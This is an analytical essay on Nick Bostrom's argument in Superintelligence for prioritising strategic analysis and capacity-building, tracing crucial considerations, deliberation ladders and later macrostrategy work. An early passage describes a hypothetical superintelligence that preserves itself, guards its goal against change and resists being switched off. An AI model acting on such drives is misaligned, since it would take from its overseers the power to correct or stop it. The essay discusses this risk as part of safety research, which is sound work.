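# Nick Bostrom's case in Superintelligence for putting strategic analysis first

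## The uncertainty Bostrom was responding to

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what may happen once machines surpass human beings in general intelligence. Bostrom then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. By superintelligence he means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. A machine that matched people in every field could also match them at designing machines, so it could help build a better machine, which could help build a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Bostrom uses the term for a rapid rise from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence.

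Such a machine could be very hard to control. Whatever its final goal, it would have reasons to keep itself running, protect that goal from change and gather resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. A superintelligence whose only aim was to settle a mathematical conjecture might turn the whole planet into computing hardware and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Bostrom's "control problem" is the task of making a superintelligence do what its makers intend, or should want. Failure would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

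In the surveys Bostrom collected, researchers' combined median estimate was a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. "Human-level" meant able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and he thought the respondents put too little weight on late dates. He also thought it more likely than they did both that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level machine intelligence and that the outcome would be either extremely good or extremely bad.

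Few people were working on any of this. Bostrom writes that the founders of artificial intelligence mostly never considered that machines might surpass the human level, let alone that their own work might be dangerous. When he spoke about research on the control problem in the summer of 2014, the groups he mentioned were his own institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Anyone who joined them would often find it unclear which actions would lower the risk and which would raise it. Bostrom responds to that difficulty in the book's last chapter, "Crunch time".

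### Not knowing the sign

Six days after the British publication Bostrom gave a talk on the difficulty itself, at an Oxford conference on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. In the talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), Bostrom began his account of how to judge actions with chess. A chess program cannot calculate to the end of the game. It looks some moves ahead and then scores the resulting position with a rough formula:

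score = c₁ × material + c₂ × mobility + c₃ × king safety + c₄ × centre control + …

Economists do something similar when they judge a policy by its effects on output, employment, equality and the environment. Bostrom wanted to know what terms such a formula would have for someone who cares about the whole future of humanity. As a first approximation, he proposed a rule he calls maxipok, which is to choose the action that makes existential catastrophe least likely. He presented it as a rule of thumb that will sometimes give the wrong answer. It is also too abstract to act on, because nobody can tell from a grant proposal how it would affect the probability of extinction. So people need to judge actions by their effects on more tangible quantities, such as the speed of progress in computer hardware.

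The sign of such a quantity is whether we want more or less of it. Bostrom suggested setting aside, for the moment, how much anyone could change it. A chess player who slightly misjudges the value of the centre will play slightly worse, but if they have the sign of "material" wrong and believe that losing pieces is good, calculating better will make them lose faster.

He called the useful quantities signposts, and a good one has to strike a compromise. "Maximise expected value" certainly has the right sign, but it gives no help in choosing between two actions. "Maximise the number of people in this room" is easy to measure, and nobody has strong reasons to think it good or bad. Bostrom's slides for the talk carry twelve candidates, under a heading that calls them "(very) tentative":

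| Bostrom's guess, July 2014 | Quantity |
|---|---|
| More or faster | Solutions to the control problem; biological enhancement of human cognition; the lead of the front-running AI project over its rivals; the effective altruism movement; international peace and cooperation |
| Less or slower | Computer hardware; artificial intelligence; nanotechnology |
| Probably less or slower | Whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain as software); synthetic biology |
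| Undecided | Economic growth; prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes |

Bostrom reasoned that faster computers would probably bring AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. They might also lower the skill needed to build AI, and he preferred that its builders understand what they were doing. A long lead for one project seemed good to him because a team several years ahead could slow down near the end to add safety measures without losing its lead. He said these arguments were not conclusive, because if some other technology were about to destroy humanity, it might be better to gamble on AI as early as possible.

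The undecided entries are the more surprising ones. Most people take economic growth to be good, but Bostrom found it very difficult to tell whether it is good or bad overall, and reported that people who had thought hard about it disagreed. Even preventing medium-sized disasters may do harm, because such a disaster may prompt safeguards against a larger one. He gave the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that staff no longer have to type in every address. The department runs a little better, but perhaps the department's main effect on the world is to speed up AI, in which case the secretary may have made things worse.

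### The broken compass

Bostrom calls a consideration that can flip a sign in this way a crucial consideration, and he explained the idea with the example of a hiker. The hiker is crossing a forest with a map and a compass and making small, sensible adjustments, such as working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load. Then the hiker notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle may be pointing in any direction. The earlier reasoning about the exact bearing is now worthless because it relied on that needle.

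A crucial consideration is an idea or argument that would change the direction of our efforts and not only their details. Bostrom also gave a more precise definition for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being that results. Given a fixed standard of value and a large intermediate goal that seems to serve it, such as faster growth, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of reaching that goal. He uses the term "crucial consideration components" for ideas that settle nothing alone but might do so when combined with an idea nobody has found yet.

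Sometimes one crucial consideration overturns another, and a third overturns that. Bostrom's name for such a sequence is a deliberation ladder. His comic example was whether to vote in a national election, where ten successive arguments alternate between yes and no. The serious one concerned funding for nanotechnology, the manufacture of things with atomic precision, and it drew partly on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. It goes like this:

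1. Fund it. Nanotechnology could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Do not fund it. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, and with them a major existential risk.
3. Fund it. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will build it, which is worse.
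4. Do not add funding. The responsible people are already ahead. More money would only get them there sooner, with less time to prepare for the dangers.
5. Push as hard as possible. Almost nobody is preparing, and nobody will until a massive project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower technological base and takes longer to finish, so an early start means more years of serious preparation.
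6. Oppose extra funding. Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive before nanotechnology and remove much of its danger. Both carry grave risks of their own, but humanity would have to face those anyway, and nanotechnology would do nothing to reduce them. It is better for nanotechnology to come later.
7. Do not oppose it. Opposition would alienate nanotechnologists and make its authors look anti-science to everyone else. A small group has little influence on national budgets, and would do better to befriend the researchers and help them add safeguards.

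Almost every step builds on the facts of the previous one and adds something it left out. In the third, nanotechnology is still dangerous, and the new consideration is what would happen if responsible people stayed away. In both the fourth and fifth, time to prepare is what matters, and they differ only over whether money shortens or lengthens it. Stopping at any step therefore looks arbitrary. Someone who settles on the fourth has simply not thought of the fifth yet, and Bostrom saw no clear reason to think that the seventh was the last.

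The steps do not all change the conclusion by the same amount, though. The conclusion at the fifth step is "push as hard as possible", while at the seventh it is only "do not oppose", and the seventh depends more on what a small group can achieve than on what nanotechnology would do. Bostrom also does not weight the steps. He presents each as though it outweighed everything before it, but someone who assigned even rough weights might find that one or two dominate and the conclusion stops changing. The example is good evidence that the direction of a policy can depend on an argument nobody has yet raised, but weaker evidence that the direction will keep reversing indefinitely.

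The sixth step applies differential technological development, a principle that Bostrom sets out in chapter 14 of the book. It says that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that reduce it. The principle rests on the conjecture that people will eventually develop every important capability that technology can provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If so, the choice is about the order in which technologies arrive, not whether they arrive.

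### Why private life is different

Few people climb a ladder like this when they decide where to live or whether to have children. Bostrom offered several explanations. Billions of people have tried to live a good life by ordinary standards, with constant feedback on what works. Evolution has probably also shaped people to want things they can get. Nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation over millions of years, and a utilitarian's concerns extend to distant galaxies and to societies unlike any that have existed.

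The goal itself is also hard to define. If the universe might be infinite, a utilitarian has to compare infinite quantities of good and explain how any action could change them. Even on Earth, if insects are sentient, there are so many of them that a policy's effect on them might outweigh its effect on people. Ordinary preferences do not scale with numbers in this way. Hardly any parent, for example, thinks it a thousand times better to raise a thousand children than to raise one.

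His remaining explanations concern the time when he was writing. Humanity may be approaching a turning point, perhaps the arrival of superintelligence, that is close enough to see in outline but too far off for anyone to know what to do about it. Researchers had also only recently found some of the concepts they were using to explore these questions, so they kept making new discoveries.

These explanations apply fully only to someone who gives the far future most of the weight, as Bostrom's thoroughgoing utilitarian does. People with more ordinary aims can be more confident about what to do. Bostrom therefore suggested that someone whose altruistic conclusions keep reversing should perhaps give more weight to self-interest until those conclusions become steadier. If the reversals come from newly found concepts, they may become less frequent as people work out what those concepts imply.

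Bostrom suggested what he called plausible things to try a little of, though he had no crisp answer to the predicament. These were to avoid hasty and irrevocable action, pay for more analysis, and build up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely about such questions. He also advised discounting any single new argument. If startling arguments keep appearing every few years, the latest one should probably shift your estimates less than it first seems it should.

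### Earlier versions of the idea

Bostrom had been thinking about these questions since he was a student. *Predictions from Philosophy* (1997), a manuscript from his time at the London School of Economics, proposed a kind of philosophy that aims at prediction. He wanted polymaths to survey the whole of science and work out what it meant for humanity's long-term goals, a job he thought specialists left to politicians and the popular press. One of his examples was superintelligence, a discipline he described as "yet to be founded". He gave superintelligence itself a better than even chance of becoming a reality within 40 years, a more confident forecast than any he committed himself to in the opening chapter of the 2014 book.

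The manuscript already contains something like a reversal. Finding that life had arisen independently on Mars could be bad news, even though our natural response would be joy. If life starts easily, the galaxy should be full of civilisations. We see none, so something must stop them from spreading, and one possibility is that they destroy themselves soon after reaching our stage. The tone is still hopeful, however. Bostrom's theme in 1997 was how much philosophers might be able to foresee, and he gave little space to the possibility that well-meant efforts were misdirected.

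That possibility is prominent a decade later in *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), Bostrom's short précis on the moral obligations of inventors, funders and voters during a technological revolution. He looked back at earlier revolutions and concluded that people should be more modest about foreseeing long-term effects. Gutenberg's press helped bring about the Reformation and mass literacy, and an improved version was later used to print *Mein Kampf*.

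The full paper, *Technological revolutions* (2007), followed in a collection of essays on nanotechnology. Its list of obstacles to ethical judgement includes the unpredictability of long-term effects and the way such a revolution reshapes culture, and perhaps human nature, along with material conditions. According to *Crucial consideration*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom introduced that term in this paper. He wrote that we might be neglecting a consideration that, given its due weight, would show our struggles so far to have been "orthogonal or worse" to the right direction. He cites the paper for this idea in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*.

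## Why Bostrom put analysis and capacity-building first

"Crunch time" is only six pages long in the 2014 hardback (pages 255 to 260, or 314 to 320 in the 2016 paperback). Bostrom opens the chapter with the predicament he described at Oxford and spends the rest of it on what people should work on despite that predicament.

### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom starts with a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. He finds this harsh but partly true, because he values a discovery by how much sooner it makes the result available. If one mathematician had not found a proof, another would usually have found it later. If that would have taken another five years, the first mathematician's contribution is five years of having the proof, which for many theorems is not worth much.

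Having a result slightly sooner can matter a great deal if people put it to practical use at once. It can also matter if other researchers build on it, but only if their work is itself important and urgent. Bostrom allows in an endnote that some research is worth doing for other reasons, such as educating or entertaining the people who do it. But he thinks we should compare the value of getting the theorem early with whatever else a world-class mathematician could have done with the same years.

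Solving a problem slightly sooner can matter more when there is a deadline. Suppose researchers would solve the control problem in 2062, and extra effort now would bring the solution forward to 2060. Those two years could decide whether humanity survives the intelligence explosion if it comes in 2061, but they make little difference if it comes in 2050 or 2080. Nobody knows the date, so the two years are worth the probability that the explosion falls between 2060 and 2062, multiplied by everything at stake. These dates are invented, but they show why Bostrom treats a small gain in time on the control problem so differently from the same gain on a question with no deadline, such as what reality is fundamentally made of.

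Superintelligent machines, or even moderately enhanced humans, would answer philosophical questions better than we can. Bostrom therefore suggests that the quickest way to make progress in philosophy may be to postpone much of it and work instead on making sure we have competent successors.

Some philosophical questions need answers before anyone builds a superintelligence, because the builders may have to put those answers into the machine. In chapter 13, Bostrom explains that some mistakes are tolerable. An AI that starts with slightly wrong beliefs about the world should correct them as evidence comes in, but it may never find a reason to change a badly wrong decision theory, the rule it uses to get from beliefs and goals to choices.

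Bostrom limits the claim in another endnote, suggesting only that, at the margin, some of the best minds might want to change subject once they realise that machines could soon outdo them. He is not suggesting that nobody should do pure mathematics or philosophy, and he thinks it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity wherever it goes.

Even this modest version assumes that someone brilliant at number theory would also be good at the control problem, which isn't obvious. Pure mathematicians may also be developing concepts that safety researchers will later need. Bostrom gives credit for such building blocks, but it is hard to tell in advance which theorems they will be.

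### How to choose a problem

Bostrom wants people to choose problems that are important and also urgent, meaning that we need the solution before the intelligence explosion. These criteria are not enough, because well-meant work on such problems may still do harm. For example, solving some technical problems in AI could speed up machine intelligence more than it would advance methods of controlling it.

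To guard against this, he prefers robustly positive-value problems, meaning those whose solution would help across a wide range of scenarios. He also wants people to work on them in ways acceptable from many moral points of view.

Finally, the problem should be elastic, meaning that one extra unit of effort makes a large difference. World peace would be highly desirable, but it fails this test because many people are already working on it against formidable obstacles, and a few more would be unlikely to change much. Bostrom thinks the same is probably true of making people kinder, unless somebody has a breakthrough idea for doing it.

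Later in 2014, a Reddit reader asked Bostrom for examples of robustly positive problems. He replied in *Science AMA Series* (2014) that it is a matter of degree, and that it is surprisingly hard to think of any problem whose solution would certainly be good on balance. He offered kindness, collective wisdom, and better ways to promote peace and compromise. He had used kindness and peace in the book to illustrate low elasticity. The overlap is probably because, when nearly everyone agrees that something is good, many people have usually tried to bring it about already. To pass both tests, a problem must be clearly worth solving and one that hardly anyone has thought to work on.

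In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015), the last discussion of an online reading group on the book, one participant questioned the preference for robustness. They said that anyone trying to do the most good should choose the option with the highest expected value, even if it helps in only a few scenarios. Preferring the robust option looked to them like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, which they called usually undesirable. But they also saw a possible defence of the preference. If people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, they will overrate the less robust projects most.

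Bostrom does not make that case in the chapter, but his step-by-step discussion of nanotechnology supports it. Anyone who stopped partway through the steps would have been too sure of their conclusion.

### Strategic analysis

Bostrom thinks strategic analysis and capacity-building best meet all these tests. By strategic analysis he means the search for crucial considerations, which are arguments that could show our efforts are aimed in the wrong direction. He is fairly confident that this search is beneficial, since a better understanding of the situation should improve whatever people do next, although he notes that strategic information can sometimes be harmful. It is urgent because early insights improve all the work that follows. He also thinks it is elastic, because so few people have looked that important insights might still be easy to find.

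The philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, came to a similar view by asking when different kinds of work on existential risk are most valuable. Ord expected this work to go on for decades and found that some kinds are more valuable early and others late. Choosing a direction, improving one's own abilities and growing the field are more valuable early, and he recommended more of all three over the following decade. An early correction to the direction benefits all the work that follows, and a person who joins early has time to train others.

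Chapter 14 has a good example of strategic analysis, on whether we should want superintelligence sooner or later. The argument for sooner is that a well-made superintelligence could protect us from asteroids, natural pandemics and the misuse of other technologies. But natural risks are small over the relevant period, so, as in the nanotechnology example, the order in which technologies arrive may matter more than the exact date.

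The case for haste also assumes that creating superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever we do it. Bostrom thinks the danger will fall significantly over several decades, partly because researchers will have had longer to work on the control problem. This expected decline is a strong reason to want superintelligence later.

This reasoning gives future people the same weight as present ones. Someone who cares only about people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we do, has a reason to hurry, because those people are dying. In an endnote, Bostrom supposes that 1% of them die each year and the intelligence explosion carries a 20% risk of extinction. If a good outcome would let the survivors live enormously long lives, bringing it forward by a year might be worth raising the risk to 21%, since a year's delay and an extra percentage point of risk each lower a person's chance of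 living to see it by about one percentage point.

Bostrom adds that most people's chance of dying in the next year is well below 1%, so a majority would vote to delay the intelligence explosion by another year if that cut the risk by one percentage point. They might vote the same way every year, and the explosion would never happen, even though everyone agreed that it should happen at some point.

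Whether delay is good depends partly on a moral question, so Bostrom wants the search for crucial considerations to cover ethics as well as facts. He expects the search to cut across many academic disciplines and admits that there is no established method for it.

That admission weakens his claim about elasticity. A neglected field may contain easy discoveries, but people may also have stayed away because nobody knows how to make progress in it. Bostrom writes that a small extra investment can make a relatively large difference when he introduces his two objectives, but he later writes only that our ignorance "might not be irremediable" when he discusses analysis itself, and this more cautious claim was better supported in 2014.

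### Building capacity

Bostrom wants to build a "support base" of people who take the future seriously, because new insights are useless without people and money to act on them. These supporters can fund research and analysis immediately, then redirect their resources if analysts find something better to do. Capacity-building therefore doesn't commit anyone to a particular view of what will help.

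Capacity-building works only if the people who hold the resources use them well. In the Oxford talk, Bostrom said we should perhaps care less about acquiring powers than about our tendency to use them wisely. He acknowledged that a crucial consideration might one day show even this to be wrong.

In this chapter, Bostrom is therefore much concerned with who joins the field. He wants a network of donors who know about existential risk and can tell good ways of reducing it from bad ones. He thinks early funders matter most, because they can shape the field's culture before people with more selfish interests establish themselves. He would even give up some short-term technical progress to fill the field with people who genuinely care about safety and want to find the truth, since they are likely to attract others like them. In an endnote to chapter 14, he predicts that if research on the control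 problem becomes fashionable, "mediocrities and cranks" will flood in.

He also cares about what he calls the social epistemology of AI projects, roughly how well a group learns and acts on what it learns. He imagines a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype AI. The prototype is finally making real progress and might become useful and profitable with a little more work. Then somebody finds a crucial consideration indicating that a completely different approach would be a bit safer.

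The team might abandon its design and everything it has achieved, or it might find clever reasons to doubt the new argument. Bostrom compares the first response to a dishonoured samurai taking his own life, and the second to a frightened octopus escaping behind a cloud of ink. He would much rather have AI built by a team that would reliably abandon its design, and he credits the researcher Carl Shulman with emphasising this point.

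He concedes that such a team would be hard to create, because it would have to make a real sacrifice on the basis of a speculative argument. His own deliberation ladders make it harder still, because a team that gave up its design whenever someone produced a clever argument would never finish anything, and the next argument might vindicate the design it had just abandoned. The octopus is wrong because its doubts come from what it stands to lose. A good team would also have to be sceptical, but equally so of arguments for carrying on. One way to encourage this would be to give the decision to people who have no stake in the prototype.

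Good social epistemology also includes keeping dangerous information secret. Bostrom expects academics to find this especially hard because they are used to publishing everything they find.

### Particular measures

Bostrom comes to technical safety work only after these two general objectives. He puts it first among some more specific aims that "could also present cost-effective opportunities for action". But he warns that some research useful for controlling a superintelligence would also be useful for building one. For example, a better way of teaching machines what people want might make them safer, but it would also make them more useful and so draw more money into AI. Bostrom thinks work that speeds up AI in this way could easily do more harm than good.

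Bostrom seems to rank technical safety work below strategic analysis and capacity-building because it was less clear that it would do more good than harm. The work was important and urgent by his standards, and it looked elastic too. He reports in chapter 14 that researchers had found most of the best ideas about the control problem within the previous decade or so, several of them while he was writing the book. If anything, this is better evidence of elasticity than he offers for strategic analysis.

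Other people doubted that anyone could usefully do technical safety work so early. Grace quotes an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the research arm of the Chinese search company Baidu, who compared it to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Ng said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. In Bostrom's terms, Ng thought the problem inelastic. A participant in *Superintelligence 29* found this somewhat reasonable but pointed out that it would be obvious when Mars was getting crowded, whereas the moment when safety research became possible might not be obvious and might come too late. Ng's objection applies less to recruiting people or analysing strategy, since neither requires knowing how advanced machines will work.

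Bostrom did not hold to the ranking very strictly. *A Difficult Topic* (2015), his response to the online magazine Edge's annual question, which that year was about machines that think, appeared within months of the book. In it he wrote that the most useful thing to do at that stage was to boost research on the control problem, both to begin making progress and to recruit top minds who would already be in place when the challenge became clearer. Such recruitment is capacity-building, so a grant to a young mathematician working on the control problem can serve both technical progress and capacity-building. It would be a mistake to read the order of topics in "Crunch time" as a low opinion of technical research.

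His other main measure is to promote good practice among AI researchers. He says those who make progress on the control problem should share it with the people building AI. Researchers may also need to restrict what their programs can do during some experiments, especially when a program repeatedly improves itself.

Bostrom also thought it was not too soon to ask AI researchers to commit to safety, and to promise more effort on it as superintelligence came closer. He wanted them to endorse the common good principle, which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wrote that such statements would not make the technology safe by themselves, but that people who made them might gradually come to mean them. He also allowed that good opportunities might occasionally arise outside these priorities,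 such as reducing another existential risk or enhancing human cognition by biological means.

### How much analysis is worth

Bostrom attaches no numbers to any of this. A made-up example, which is not from the book, shows what his case for analysis depends on. Suppose that an intervention has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting now has an expected value of

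0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Now suppose that someone first studies whether the intervention is good or bad, and goes ahead only if the answer is "good". Let q be the probability that the study finds the right sign, whichever it is. The person then gains 10 when the intervention is good and the study is right, and loses 10 when it is bad and the study is wrong:

10 × 0.6q − 10 × 0.4(1 − q) = 10q − 4

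| Accuracy of the study (q) | Expected value with no delay | Expected value if delay destroys half |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 3 |

A study that is right 80% of the time doubles the value from 2 to 4. One that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because somebody who assumed the intervention was good would be right just as often. Strategic analysis therefore has to be more reliable than the guesses people already have, and without an established method it is hard to know whether it is. Delay can also cancel the benefit. If the intervention loses half its value during the study, even 80% accuracy yields only 2, the same as acting at once.

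The example understates Bostrom's case in two ways. First, some quantities can be pushed in either direction. If the person can respond to a verdict of "bad" by doing the opposite and gaining 10 that way, acting on a study with 80% accuracy is worth 6 on average, and delay would have to destroy two thirds of the value to cancel the benefit. Second, one finding may apply to many projects. If it settles whether ten interventions like the original one are good or bad, the total gain is 20 instead of 2, without anyone repeating the study, so it helps to do the analysis early, while most of the projects are still to come.

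The losses from delay occur only if people stop and wait for the answer, and Bostrom does not tell anyone to wait. He ranks objectives for people deciding where to put extra effort, and he recommends technical safety work and better practices alongside the analysis. He also does not expect AI developers to pause. Near the end of the chapter, he compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down gently and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adults. He thinks the chance that they will all put it down is almost negligible.

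## Who took up the argument

Some people quoted the chapter "Crunch time" and built on it. Others arrived at similar priorities without mentioning it. Their work is weaker evidence of Bostrom's influence, because people facing the same uncertainty may reach the same conclusion on their own.

### Two early readings

Grace ran the reading group for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which covered one part of the book each week from autumn 2014 to spring 2015. For the final session, *Superintelligence 29*, Grace summarised the chapter in Bostrom's order and then proposed topics for further study. Some were questions for strategic analysis, including which work people should do now and which they should defer, and whether AI risk called for anything that no existing organisation was doing.

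In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* (2015), a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage called the book by far the best work yet on long-term risks from AI. But he found its final chapters "fairly abstract" and short on concrete suggestions. He thought differential technological development was hard to disagree with, but complained that Bostrom said little about which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. He also wanted to know how anyone could make scientists and engineers more conscious of safety. He doubted that the common good principle added much to older calls for building values into technology.

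Brundage did not discuss strategic analysis or capacity-building, although they are Bostrom's answer to this complaint. If nobody knows whether faster hardware is good or bad, it is too early for a list of concrete interventions. Still, Brundage had a point, because Bostrom could have told analysts much more about which questions to take up first.

### A model of when strategy pays

Siebe Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson developed Bostrom's case at length in *A Case for Strategy Research*, a 2019 article on the Effective Altruism Forum. They quote page 317 of the paperback, where Bostrom writes that "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign." Bostrom was writing about AI, but they apply the point to existential risks in general and think other areas of effective altruism need strategy research too. They say that a post by Carrick Flynn, who worked on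 AI governance at Bostrom's institute, makes the same diagnosis, though Flynn no longer endorses it.

They define strategy research as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal, and place it second in a chain of four levels:

| Level | What people do there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Decide what to care about | Adopting the goal of minimising existential risk |
| Strategy | Work out how best to reach the goal | Dividing resources among risks according to their size and timing |
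| Tactics | Work out how to carry out the plan | Finding ways to build trust between the US and Chinese governments over AI |
| Implementation | Act | Persuading decision-makers, or building up research capacity |

Rozendal and colleagues warn that people who skip the strategy level still rely on a strategy they haven't examined, such as "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that". These assumptions are often wrong in a new field, where nobody has tested them.

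Their scheme differs from Bostrom's in two ways. He ranks capacity-building beside analysis, while they put it at the bottom of the chain and warn that building a research field quickly can do lasting harm. He also wants the search for crucial considerations to include ethics, whereas they think strategy research makes most sense once a community roughly knows its goal and is unlikely to change it. That condition is hard to meet, because even Bostrom's question of whether to delay superintelligence depends partly on ethics.

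They do not think strategy research should always come first, either. They expect the total value of research at each level to follow an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, partly because the level above is still uncertain and partly because nobody has separated the questions or settled the concepts. It speeds up when each answer starts to lead to several new questions. It slows again once researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable. By then the level below is past its own slow start, and an extra researcher can do more good there.

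The article contains no equation, but the logistic function, a standard S-curve, illustrates the idea:

V(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here V is the share of the total value achieved so far, and t is the effort spent, measured from the midpoint of the curve. Moving from t = −3 to t = −2 adds about 7 percentage points, from −1 to 0 adds 23, and from 2 to 3 adds 7. An extra unit of effort therefore adds the most near the midpoint. Rozendal and colleagues suggest working at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information, which they believed in 2019 was strategy. They would still put some money into tactics and even action, and leave specialists such as moral philosophers where they are.

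This supports Bostrom's priority but assumes that research progresses differently. He hoped that early insights would be easy to find, but on an S-curve the start is one of the least productive periods. A young field is worth extra effort only if it has reached the steep part of the curve, or if getting it there is worthwhile. Rozendal and colleagues point to past discoveries, such as the realisation that synthetic biology might pose an existential risk, and to open questions whose answers would change priorities, such as how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse. These examples are better evidence that answers would be valuable than that they will come soon.

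In a footnote they quote Allan Dafoe, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who drew a different lesson from similar uncertainty. He advised newcomers to get a feel for the research landscape rather than hunt for the single most valuable problem.

Rozendal and colleagues also argue that strategy research is less likely than action to do direct harm. Someone who approaches the wrong policymakers, or approaches the right ones badly, may make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously. They say a general recommendation is less likely to be wrong and leaves more time to catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. But a mistaken strategy can misdirect every plan based on it, so the harm may be slower and more widespread. They admit that strategists might discover dangerous information, or exaggerate the uncertainty so much that careful people hold back while careless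 ones take the lead. They also think some projects will very likely waste money and talent.

The article also explained the founding of Convergence Analysis, an organisation for research of this kind. In a follow-up post, Convergence Analysis divided the work into four parts: mapping the possible actions and consequences, combining actions into strategies, modelling what each strategy would cause, and choosing between them. To find overlooked actions, its researchers suggest looking for hybrids of known ones, exaggerating part of a known one, or trying something totally different. These suggestions are a start on the method that Bostrom said was missing, but they are closer to brainstorming prompts and don't show researchers how much they have still overlooked.

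### Macrostrategy at Oxford and after

Bostrom's own institute was already doing this kind of analysis before *Superintelligence* was published. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that the idea of macrostrategy, or research on how present actions bear on humanity's long-term prospects, underpinned the institute's work, although the name came into use only in the later years. He adds that much of this research consisted of trying to discover new crucial considerations. The web page for the institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* lists investigating such considerations as the group's task. Since the institute opened in 2005, its work is better seen as the source of "Crunch time" than as a response to it.

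Some of the results bear on the book's arguments. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would drive humanity extinct. Sandberg takes this as a strong case that human-made risks are greater, which supports Bostrom's view that natural dangers are a poor reason to hurry towards superintelligence. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that so little is known about the origins of life and intelligence that a nearly empty universe is hard to rule out. This makes the lack of any sign of other civilisations, which had troubled Bostrom in 1997, weaker evidence that civilisations like ours usually come to a bad end.

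After the success of *Superintelligence*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, granted the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff grew to around 40. In 2018 the institute began paying promising young researchers to spend two years there, because many applicants for its jobs had been too narrowly focused. This looks very much like Bostrom's capacity-building, though Sandberg does not trace it to the chapter.

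Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The institute's staff blamed bureaucracy, but the journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, found that some also blamed the institute itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. For a while the institute had the people and money that Bostrom's capacity-building called for, but the university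 could stop it from using them.

Bostrom has since continued to work on macrostrategy as founder and Director of Research of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to his biography in *Media resources and contact information*. Several former colleagues, including Ord, went to Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no tie to the university. The philosopher William MacAskill and three others started it in mid-2024. In its launch announcement, Forethought called itself an AI macrostrategy group, named Bostrom's institute as an inspiration and said it would stay small.

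Forethought's researchers mostly study problems other than the control problem, such as how a small group might use AI to seize power, or how people should divide up resources in space. In 2026, its *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* placed "automated macrostrategy", meaning improving AI systems' big-picture strategic reasoning, second in a list ordered roughly by enthusiasm. The group explicitly acknowledges its debt to Bostrom's institute, but its launch announcement does not mention "Crunch time".

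### Results and drawbacks

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends macrostrategy research to people who suit it. Its career review of the field, *Macrostrategy research* (2026), lists *Superintelligence* and Bostrom's Oxford talk among the influential older works. The organisation estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI, and argues that one more could therefore make a large difference. Bostrom made the same inference in 2014, but it is less convincing now that the field has stayed small for another twelve years.

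80,000 Hours credits macrostrategy with results. Carl Shulman and Bostrom were among the researchers who pioneered the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, now has AI welfare on its agenda. MacAskill and Ord drew attention to the interests of future generations when comparing global problems. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng and others asked whether helping wild animals might be an unusually large opportunity, and a field grew out of that question. 80,000 Hours also says that macrostrategy was part of the reason work on AI risk spread to problems beyond misalignment, such as the use of AI to engineer pandemics.

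In each of these examples, people noticed a neglected problem and added it to those already being studied. None clearly shows that existing efforts were headed in the wrong direction, which was the boldest result Bostrom hoped analysis would produce. A new problem can still be a crucial consideration if it is large enough to change where most effort should go, and the moral status of AI systems might be one. Because these examples are all successes, they can't be used to estimate how often such research fails.

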